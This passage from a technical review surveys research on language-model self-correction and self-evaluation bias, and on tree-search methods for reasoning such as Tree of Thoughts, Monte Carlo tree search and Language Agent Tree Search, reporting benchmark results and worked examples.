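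*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same argument to written reasoning. A solver has to find a valid chain of deductions, while a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Facts have no such chain to check, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were reliably better at verifying facts than at producing them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. It also cites work on other tasks in which models seemed better at generating than at verifying.

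Models also tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each wrong answer was. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 20% of another model's wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

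Using a judge other than the model that produced the answer can help even if the judge is no better at solving the problems. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than self-criticism did. It also points out that when a mistake comes from missing knowledge, self-criticism cannot supply that knowledge.

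### Finding an error and repairing it

Rejecting a candidate only requires noticing that something is wrong with it, while revising one also requires finding the fault and writing something better. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. The leading models of the time were generally poor at finding a logical mistake in a series of steps, even when the mistake was unambiguous. When the researchers told them where the mistake was and had them continue from that point, results improved across five reasoning tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with.

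Repair can also fail when the feedback is perfect. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count, certain words in certain positions, or a set number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the models could revise up to eight times. The strongest models rarely failed. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, did so in 17.4%.

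Size explained only part of the difference. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 75.8% of tasks, and Qwen3 with 32 billion in 56.0%. The gaps remained when different models revised the same drafts, so they didn't come from better first attempts. One version of Qwen3 typically left the length of a text unchanged when the feedback asked it to add up to 20 words or cut up to 10.

### From Self-Refine to training for self-correction

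Two papers from March 2023 made self-criticism popular. In one of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, then criticises it in specific terms and revises it up to four times, using the earlier drafts and criticisms. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. For example, judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies in 74.6% of comparisons and its original replies in 25.4%.

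School mathematics was the exception, with gains of 0 to 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points, which suggests that finding the errors was the main difficulty.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory of failed attempts. After each failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the program includes the last few in the prompt for the next attempt. The system solved 91% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone, and completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text game.

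Each task used a different evaluator to detect failed attempts. The programming system ran tests that the model had written. In the household game, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the program compared each answer with the correct one. Only wrong answers were retried, so the loop could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

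In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without access to the correct answers. When the correct answers were used to decide when to stop, self-correction raised GPT-4's score on school word problems from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without them, its score fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice commonsense questions, also without the correct answers, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models couldn't reliably identify correct answers, and asking them to look for problems encouraged them to change their answers.

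Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains from self-correction came from weak starting prompts. On a task of writing sentences with a long list of required words, *Self-Refine* had reported a rise from 44% to 67%. Its first prompt hadn't clearly asked for all the words, although the feedback prompt had. With a clear first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

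Later tests give mixed evidence on how general the failure is. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged results from several models on about 100 questions per benchmark. *Reflexion* raised accuracy on all six benchmarks when it had outside tools, but without them it lowered accuracy on five, by 10 to 19 points. *Self-Refine*, however, raised accuracy on all six without tools, by 1 to 22 points. Its largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, where the starting score of 18.6% was below the 25% expected from guessing. The revision may therefore have corrected something simpler than reasoning on GPQA, such as answer format.

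Researchers next tried to train models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind showed why training on examples of successful corrections is not enough. The trained models tended to make only minor changes to their first answers, or learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not their own.

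Their method, called SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

Here, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and α is a positive constant. The model receives the bonus for correcting a wrong answer, an equal penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and nothing for repeating an answer. An automatic checker scores the answers during training, but the model has no checker when it is used.

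Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Before training, asking for a second attempt lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of the change came from the model spoiling fewer correct answers. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a model trained the same way improved more at fixing wrong answers, and the wrong-to-right share rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. They trained for only one round of correction.

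### People and models under the same instructions

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared how people and models revise answers. Each person or model answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. One of the three tasks was to estimate the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews. Another used 709 mathematics questions, each shown with a chosen answer that was sometimes wrong, and the task was to pick which of four explanations would lead to that answer. The last had 250 questions about the order of events in a text.

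The table shows results before and after revision. The film task uses mean squared error, so lower is better, and the other two use the fraction correct.

| | Film ratings | Mathematics | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 0.830 → 0.880 | 0.382 → 0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 0.948 → 0.953 | 0.536 → 0.520 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 0.829 → 0.815 | 0.536 → 0.548 |
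| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 0.801 → 0.787 | 0.528 → 0.528 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 0.776 → 0.775 | 0.492 → 0.484 |
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 0.750 → 0.743 | 0.456 → 0.464 |

People improved on all three tasks, by 17.8%, 6.0% and 4.7% relative to where they started. No model did, and every model got worse at film ratings. On mathematics, letting a model revise up to five times brought almost no improvement beyond the first revision.

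Tao and colleagues also compared revision with simply answering again without seeing the first answer, ten times for each model and task. Their figures include a significant improvement from revision, although they conclude that there was none. On the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.548 when it revised and 0.530 when it answered again (p = 0.002). That gain of 1.8 percentage points equals people's average gain on the task.

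Another experiment separated finding errors from repairing them. On the mathematics task, the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, but not what the right answer was. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers. After being told they were wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer 41.3% of the time, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Choosing at random among the other three options would succeed 33.3% of the time. Llama and Mistral found the right answer only about 17% of the time. The rest of the time, they kept the answer they had been told was wrong or switched to another wrong one.

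The comparison between people and models has several limits. The five main models date from 2024 and early 2025. The human participants were not experts, and some of their improvement may have come from reading the question more carefully the second time. The instructions presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether the reader agreed, which invites disagreement. When a neutral prompt asked the models to make changes only if they found a specific error, they revised far fewer film ratings, and the harm was reduced but not eliminated.

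The study also tests revision after the answer is complete. Reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer, so a first answer from DeepSeek-R1 may already include several corrections that the test doesn't count.

Two newer models, tested in that appendix only on the mathematics task, gave similar results. Averaged over five runs, accuracy fell from 96.78% to 96.36% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.21% to 83.14% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini's drop is about as large as the variation between runs, and GPT-5.2's is larger. Revision still doesn't help on this task, and it may do slight harm.

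### Whether revision can help without new information

Tao and colleagues explain their results by claiming that, in general, a model cannot become less uncertain about the right answer by rereading its own answer, because that answer contains no outside information. The model produced it from the question and some random choices.

This argument holds for a reasoner that has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Such a reasoner would never be uncertain about a mathematics problem, because the answer follows from the question. The argument would also rule out any benefit from thinking before the first answer, yet written steps greatly raised accuracy in Kurtulush's experiment without adding any outside information.

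A reasoner with limited computation can learn from further computation alone. Someone looking for two factors of 8,051 might guess 71 and 113, multiply them, get 8,023 and reject the guess. They learn that the guess is wrong without getting any new information about the world. The people in Tao's study also improved without outside information, so not everyone who revises needs it to improve.

SAT problems provide a direct counterexample in models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models solved SAT problems and then revisited their answers without tools or hints. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, revision removed 66% of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

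On harder reasoning and knowledge tests, the same models changed up to 13% of answers from right to wrong, and most gains were smaller. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to check the answers in each part of one benchmark. Revision tended to help more where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the model restate the problem between attempts as a general template with its variables and constraints, then solve it again, instead of criticising its previous answer. This method raised GPT-4o mini's score from 38.8% to 87.8% on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Over five tasks, o3-mini's average rose from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%.

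These gains show that further computation can help without outside information, but not that rereading an answer is the best way to use that computation. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether longer reasoning before the first answer, or several independent answers, would have done as well. Tao's models usually couldn't compute much, because the instructions asked for a one- or two-sentence explanation. His results are good evidence that a brief request to agree or disagree doesn't help a model, but they don't support a claim about revision in general.

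### When to trust a revision

Whether revision pays depends heavily on how often the first answer was right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If A is the accuracy before revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate.

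Revision therefore helps only if the recovery rate divided by the harm rate is greater than A/(1 − A). When accuracy is 50%, the recovery rate only has to be higher than the harm rate. When accuracy is 90%, it has to be more than nine times as high, and at 95%, more than 19 times.

This helps explain how a strong model in Tao's results can be good at noticing its mistakes and still gain nothing from revision. On the mathematics task, models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they had some sense of which were wrong. But their starting accuracies were between 75% and 94.8%, so they had to change wrong answers 3 to 18 times as often as right ones just to keep accuracy from falling. Many changes to wrong answers also produced another wrong answer.

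Zhang tested 29 open models on three benchmarks. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On the yes-or-no questions, each of five revision prompts lowered the average score of 11 models. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a changed answer caused more additional errors than additional corrections.

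A program can also decide case by case whether to revise an answer. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether revision would help, based on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% when the classifier chose which to revise. For another Qwen model on cause and effect, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the useful revisions and left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that all the test questions were kept separate from the tuning. The results do show that a classifier should beat both always revising and never revising before anyone relies on it.

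### How reasoning models handle their own errors

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the written reasoning of four open models and let them continue. On school mathematics, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but their final answer was right. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, explicitly corrected the mistake in 43% of cases.

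The models rarely recovered like this from their own mistakes. When their reasoning on the same problems went wrong without interference, they reached the right final answer only about 5% to 11% of the time. A likely reason is that the model wouldn't normally make the planted mistake, so it conflicts with what the model would otherwise compute, whereas a natural mistake reflects what the model already gets wrong. This also fits with the models that accepted their own wrong answers about medical images. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well a model can check itself.

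The researchers then compared activations, the vectors that the network's layers produce as it runs. They subtracted the average activations of ordinary correct runs from those of runs that had silently recovered. Adding this difference to the network's activations made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. So these models already have at least part of the ability to notice errors, though they don't fully use it on their own mistakes.

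### Signs that an evaluator is failing

The clearest warning sign is a right answer changed to a wrong one. Detecting this requires problems with known answers and a count of changes in both directions, because the two can cancel out in overall accuracy. When Wan and colleagues applied *Self-Refine* to o3-mini in the Game of 24, accuracy stayed at 86.7% because 11.2% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 11.2% from wrong to right. For DeepSeek-R1, 37.8% went from right to wrong and only 5.1% from wrong to right, which lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 52.0%. Such errors do even more harm in a tree search, because it prunes whole branches.

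An evaluator that nearly always gives the same verdict isn't selecting anything. ChatGPT, for example, approved 94% of its own mathematics solutions. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 99% of its clues when Stav and colleagues had it reconsider them in the word game Codenames, and its score fell. It is also a bad sign when an evaluator's verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, or when it judges its own wrong answers more leniently than similar ones it didn't write. Hiding the author's name doesn't remove an evaluator's bias toward its own answers, so testing for that bias requires answers from several models.

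Even without known answers, repetition can be a warning sign. In Jiang and colleagues' writing tasks with exact feedback, failing models often repeated an earlier draft exactly and were much less likely to succeed afterward. Removing the earlier conversation changed how often models escaped the repetition but didn't reliably improve the final result.

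## Running the steps as a tree search

Besides good candidates, accurate simulation and a reliable evaluator, a search needs a way to decide which partial solution to work on next. The most direct way is to have an ordinary program outside the language model make that decision. The program stores partial solutions as a tree, prompts the model for next steps and scores, chooses which branches to extend or drop, and handles backtracking. Each prompt covers one small task, such as listing possible moves from a position or rating one position.

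### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

The best-known system of this kind comes from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao and colleagues, 2023). A "thought" is one step of a solution, and its size depends on the problem. It can be a line of arithmetic, a word in a crossword or a plan for a whole passage. The simpler of the system's two algorithms works like this:

1. Start with a list that contains only the problem.
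2. For each partial solution on the list, ask the model for possible next steps, and attach each one to make a longer partial solution.
3. Ask the model to score every new partial solution.
4. Keep the best few and drop the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete.

The main test was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each once. Every step replaces two numbers with the result of one operation. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives up to six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are at most 36 first steps. The remaining three numbers allow at most 18 second steps, and the last two allow at most 6 third steps. The tree therefore has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of operations. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 for the same kind of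 puzzle because it allows only one subtraction and one division per pair.

The model proposes first steps, and the program works from the numbers that each one leaves:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes: 4 × (19 − 13) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

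The program doesn't have the last column, so it asks the model to rate reaching 24 from the remaining numbers as sure, likely or impossible. It asks three times for each candidate because the answers vary, then keeps the five best-scoring partial solutions. If 4, 4, 10 is among them, the model can propose 10 − 4 = 6 at the next level. That leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. Written as one expression, the solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

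If the search keeps five partial solutions per level, it makes one request for proposals at the first level and five at each of the next two, or 11 in all. If every request returned eight candidates, the model would have to rate 88 partial solutions three times each, for a total of 264 ratings per puzzle. An ordinary program could try all 3,888 sequences in a fraction of a second, so the game is useful only as a test.

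### What the search added in 2023

On 100 of the harder puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with ordinary written reasoning and 74% with the tree search. The tree search solved 45% when it kept only one partial solution per level. In about 60% of attempts with written reasoning, the first operation made the puzzle unsolvable, and the model could not go back.

The comparison of 4% with 74% is between a single attempt and a search that makes many requests. GPT-4 solved 49% of the puzzles when it wrote 100 separate solutions to each and any correct one counted. Those 100 attempts generated about 6,700 tokens per puzzle, and the search generated 5,500. The search still cost more, $0.74 against $0.47, because it sent the model more text to read. For a similar amount of generated text, the search gained 25 percentage points over repeated attempts, which is a good result but much smaller than the 70-point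 gain over a single attempt.

Yao and colleagues also swapped models to test which part of the search mattered more, and found that proposing good steps was harder than scoring them in this game. The search solved 19% of puzzles when GPT-3.5 both proposed and scored the steps, 31% when GPT-4 took over the scoring, and 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 scored them.

The crossword experiment was a harder test of pruning and backtracking. The program filled 5-by-5 crosswords one word at a time, trying the most promising word first. After each word, it prompted the model to check whether every remaining clue could still be answered with the letters in place. If the model rated any clue impossible, the program dropped that branch and returned to the previous choice. It stopped after 100 steps and output the board with the most words filled in.

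| Method, with GPT-4 | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Written reasoning | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Tree search, best board it visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

There were only 20 puzzles, so the last column reflects just a handful of successes. The percentages for words are more informative, and they fall by two thirds without backtracking. The bottom row shows that the search reached the correct board in seven puzzles but output it in only four, because it chose the board with the most words filled in, which is a crude rule.

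Tree search helped little on tasks that GPT-4 already handled well. It scored 90% on school word problems, against 86% for written reasoning, and 83% against 82% on questions that mostly required knowledge. On a creative writing task, direct answers received an automatic coherence score of 6.19. Tree search raised the score to 7.56 at about five times the cost, but having the model revise its direct answer raised it to 7.67.

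### The same puzzles without the program

Later models solve most such puzzles by writing out their reasoning, with no search program. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 92.8% this way, Gemini 2.0 Flash 90.4%, DeepSeek-V3 66.4% and GPT-4o 62.0%. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. The puzzles came from a general collection of 1,362 and were probably easier on average than those GPT-4 was tested on in 2023, so comparing the scores may overstate the improvement since then.

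*A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) reports much lower scores for reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. In June 2025, without using code, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of puzzles, OpenAI's o3 54% and DeepSeek-R1 47%. On the harder half, o3 fell to 22%. The most common mistake was declaring that a puzzle had no solution, and doing this once made the models more likely to do it again on later puzzles. The paper concludes that trial-and-error search remains hard for language models.

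The test format probably explains part of this. Each prompt contained 25 puzzles, so a model had to divide its effort among them, and giving up on some could make it more likely to give up on later ones. In tests by Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 84.7% of its Game of 24 puzzles before any revision. A search program starts each puzzle afresh, so giving up on one would not have affected the others.

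Search programs have also improved, and the Game of 24 no longer separates good methods from bad ones. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 93.7% on the game for a program that grows several trees and 100% for its own method. That method builds one tree three levels deep from the four numbers and another one level deep backwards from 24, then uses ordinary code to look for a match between them. For example, a branch that reaches 4 and 6 is finished because 4 × 6 = 24.

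### The order in which to explore

Search algorithms differ in which partial solution they extend next. Breadth-first search extends every candidate at one level before going deeper. It can't miss a short solution, but the number of candidates multiplies at each level. In the Game of 24, it grows from 36 after one step to 648 after two.

Beam search controls this growth by keeping a fixed number of candidates per level. *Tree of Thoughts* uses a beam search with a width of five for the Game of 24, although the paper calls it breadth-first search. Beam search never returns to a candidate it has dropped.

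Depth-first search, which *Tree of Thoughts* used for crosswords, follows one branch until it ends or looks hopeless, then goes back to the most recent choice. It produces a complete answer quickly and needs little memory. But if a wrong first choice looks slightly better than the right one, the program may use its entire budget exploring that branch. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) calls this the "initial-commitment" problem.

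Monte Carlo tree search uses the results so far to choose which branches to explore next. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made the algorithm famous. Reasoning via Planning, the early system that used one language model both to act and to predict, also uses it. The algorithm repeats four operations. It walks down the tree from the root, choosing a branch at each position. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one or more new positions. It then simulates from a new position to an outcome, or has an evaluator estimate that outcome. Finally, it uses the result to update the average for every move along the path.

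A formula chooses the branch on the way down. The program takes the move with the highest value of

Q + w × √(ln N / n).

Q is the average result of all simulations that have gone through the move, so it favours moves that have done well. N is the number of times the program has visited the current position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move from there. The square root shrinks as n grows, which gives rarely tried moves a larger bonus. The logarithm of N makes a move's bonus rise slowly while the program tries other moves, so the program eventually tries that move again. The constant w sets how much exploration counts relative to past results.

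Suppose the program has visited a position 10 times, w is 1 and there are two moves. It has tried move A seven times with an average result of 0.6, and move B three times with an average of 0.5. A scores 0.6 + √(2.30/7) = 1.17 and B scores 0.5 + √(2.30/3) = 1.38, so the program tries B despite its lower average. If that simulation fails, with a result of 0, B's average drops to 0.375 and its score to 1.15. A now scores 1.19, so the program tries A next. Each result changes what the program tries next, as the first section's checklist requires.

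The formula needs many visits before its averages become reliable. A Go program can run thousands of simulations per move, but each simulation by a language model may take many seconds. *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2025) allowed Reasoning via Planning up to 10 simulations per problem. Its benchmark also covered *Tree of Thoughts*, voting and OpenAI's o1, on eleven sets of problems. The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) reports that no method was consistently best.

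### Language Agent Tree Search

Language Agent Tree Search, which Zhou, Yan and colleagues published in 2023, applies Monte Carlo tree search to agents that act in an environment, such as a shopping website or a programming task with tests. Each position in the tree contains the actions taken so far and what the environment returned. The program samples several actions from the model, carries them out and stores the environment's responses, whereas other systems have the model imagine the moves.

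A new position's score combines the model's own rating with how often the model proposed the action leading there across repeated samples. The program continues from the best new position until the task ends, then passes the outcome back up the tree. When an attempt fails, the model adds a reflection to its later prompts, as in *Reflexion*. One failure can therefore influence otherwise unrelated branches, which the averages of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search cannot do.

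With GPT-4, the system solved 92.7% of the HumanEval programming problems, against 91% for *Reflexion*, which does not use tree search. As with *Reflexion*, the program received feedback on whether its answers to questions about Wikipedia articles were correct. The method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out many live websites.

### When the evaluator prunes the right branch

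In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes ruled out a correct board because it mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the program reached the correct board in four of the 20 puzzles, including three that the version with pruning had failed to solve within 100 steps. Yet pruning still helped overall, raising the share of correct words from 41.5% to 60%, because without it the program wasted most of its steps on hopeless boards.

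*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) proves that a very simple search method is optimal when the program can evaluate partial solutions perfectly. The paper treats each partial solution as a state from which the model moves at random to a next state, and it lets the program resume from any state it has seen. A state's value is the average number of further steps that the best possible program would need to reach the goal from there. If the program knows these values exactly, it should generate a next step from the current state, move to the new state if its value is lower, and otherwise discard it and generate another.

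In their example, every step has an even chance of going forward or into a dead end. If the goal is 20 steps away, a program that recognises dead ends needs to generate about 40 steps on average. A program that can only make complete attempts from the beginning succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million.

The optimal program never goes back more than one step. Depth-first and Monte Carlo search often go back much further. In this model, the only reason to do so is that an earlier score was wrong, so elaborate backtracking largely compensates for bad evaluation.

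How well a program can compensate depends on the kind of error. Azarmehr and colleagues show that if errors are random and independent, the program can average repeated evaluations and still search efficiently. If an adversary chooses the errors, even small ones can make an efficient search impossible. No adversary chooses a language model's errors, but they aren't independent either. If the program asks the model three times whether "agend" is a word, it will probably get the same wrong answer each time. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more sampling reduces random error but can leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

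In practice nobody knows the true values, so the researchers used a more tolerant version with approximate scores. It solved 81% of Game of 24 puzzles using 15,300 tokens per puzzle, counting both prompts and answers, while *Tree of Thoughts* solved 74% using 19,200. The 81% is from the better of two runs, so some of the gap may be luck.

### When branching outruns the budget

Adding two numbers to the Game of 24 makes the search tree 5,400 times as large. With six numbers there are up to 90 first steps and 60 second steps before four numbers remain, giving about 21 million sequences in total. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts 30,965,760 ways to build an expression from six numbers. A beam of five might have kept most of the sensible first steps in the four-number game, but here it keeps only 5 of 90, and those steps are hard to judge with the goal five operations away.

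Scoring uses up the budget as well, and Pendurkar and Sharon save that cost by not asking the model for scores. A language model already assigns a probability to every step it writes, so their program uses these probabilities to guide the search, following an older algorithm called Levin tree search. It always extends the partial solution with the lowest

cost = depth / probability,

where the probability is that of the whole sequence of steps so far. Suppose the model gives two first steps probabilities of 51% and 49%. Their costs are 1/0.51 = 1.96 and 1/0.49 = 2.04, so the program extends the first. If the first step's two continuations are equally likely, each has a probability of 25.5% and a cost of 2/0.255 = 7.8. The program therefore goes back and extends the other first step, where a depth-first search would have carried on down.

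This rule guarantees that if the tree contains a complete answer at depth 4 with a probability of 1%, the program will reach a complete answer within 4/0.01 = 400 extensions. That answer may be wrong, and the guarantee covers only steps that the model proposed. With a fixed number of requests, the method matched or beat depth-first and beam search on block puzzles, logic questions and sorting, across four models. It depends on the model giving the right steps a reasonably high probability, and it would take a very long time to find a solution that the model rates as very unlikely.

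A tree search is also harder to justify on a tight budget. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (2025) finds that written reasoning often does better than *Tree of Thoughts* or *Reflexion* when a program can retry after a failure.

### No small set of moves

A language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens at every point, while a chess player usually has only a few dozen legal moves. A single reasoning step may contain 50 tokens, and most of the resulting steps differ only in wording, so the tree can fill with near-duplicates. Partial reasoning is also harder to judge than a chess position, because half an argument may not yet contain anything right or wrong.

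The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into both problems while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers had the model divide its answers into marked steps and searched over those steps using a value model, a network trained to estimate how promising a partial answer is. They then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle, as AlphaGo's successors had done with board games.

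The search space for token generation is exponentially larger than for chess. The developers capped the number of continuations from each position, but this could trap the model in local optima. The search also relied on a value model to guide every step, so the quality of that model limited how well the search could perform, and it is hard to train a value model that can judge individual reasoning steps. The developers could not reproduce the cycle of improvement that had worked for Go.

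DeepSeek's negative result concerns only the use of search to train a model, though people often read it more broadly. *DeepSeek-R1* says that tree search with an already trained value model can help when the model is answering questions. It also suggests voting or tree search as a complement to R1's long reasoning, which sometimes gets stuck on a wrong approach. Voting among many answers raised R1's score on one mathematics test from 79.8% to 86.7%. The negative result also comes from a single company's attempt, which the paper describes in a few paragraphs without figures for the failed runs.

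Work from 2026 responds by searching over a small set of ways to proceed and leaving the wording to the model. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that reasoning models tend to begin a step with a word that sets its direction, such as "Wait", "So" or "Alternatively". When they had a larger model choose only the first token of each of a smaller model's steps, accuracy rose by an average of 6.2%, although those tokens made up just 2.9% of the text.

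The search pauses at the end of every step and tries each word on a short list by running the model one token further. Two small estimators then score the results. One is trained to imitate a larger model's choice of word, and the other predicts how far along the solution is. The program picks a word at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be chosen, and the model continues from there. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 3.5 for one with 7 billion, and the text became about 22% shorter.

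Answers in these tests could be at most 4,096 tokens long, and the models' ordinary reasoning averaged about 2,000 on the harder sets. Some of that reasoning must have reached the limit, so part of the gain may come from finishing within it. The method also looks only one token ahead. By the checklist, it makes a better-informed choice at each step but doesn't backtrack.

*MIRAGE* chooses at a higher level, among 20 ways of looking at a problem, such as algebraic or probabilistic. A small trained model ranks them, and the main model tries them in order until it is confident enough in an answer. This raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the Game of 24 from 66.4% to 91.2%, with an average of 1.9 attempts. GPT-4o, however, scored lower with this method (76.4%) than with a combination of five varied prompts (85.6%). Each figure comes from a single run.

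Research on the web has even less of a fixed set of moves, because the agent can type any query. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TreeSeeker*, reduce the choice to three operations: continue a promising line of inquiry, open a new one, or abandon one and return to an earlier point. A language model rates each operation's expected progress, its uncertainty and its risk as low, medium or high, which count as 0, 1 and 2. The program performs the operation with the highest

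value + uncertainty − risk.

As in Monte Carlo tree search, uncertainty counts in an operation's favour because trying something unfamiliar yields more information. In one example, the program kept confusing two levels of local government while researching the Chinese region of Xinjiang. It rated that line of inquiry as risky, replaced it with a short note on why it had failed, and went back to try another check. The system scored 56.3 on one benchmark of hard research questions. The tree itself contributed to this score, which fell by 8.3 points without the ability to branch and return and by 4.3 points without the ratings.

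### Kambhampati's case for an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, draws a stronger conclusion from the unreliability of evaluators. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argue that a language model should suggest plans and a separate, sound checker (one that never accepts an incorrect plan) should decide whether they work.

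They argue that a model uses a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas real planning takes longer on harder problems. They infer that a model succeeds mainly by recalling plans similar to ones in its training data. As evidence, they report that GPT-4's performance collapsed on block puzzles when they replaced the names of objects and actions with misleading ones, although the logic was unchanged and a planning program would be unaffected. They also argue that checking a plan requires the same kind of reasoning as making one, so a model that cannot plan cannot fix its plans by criticising them.

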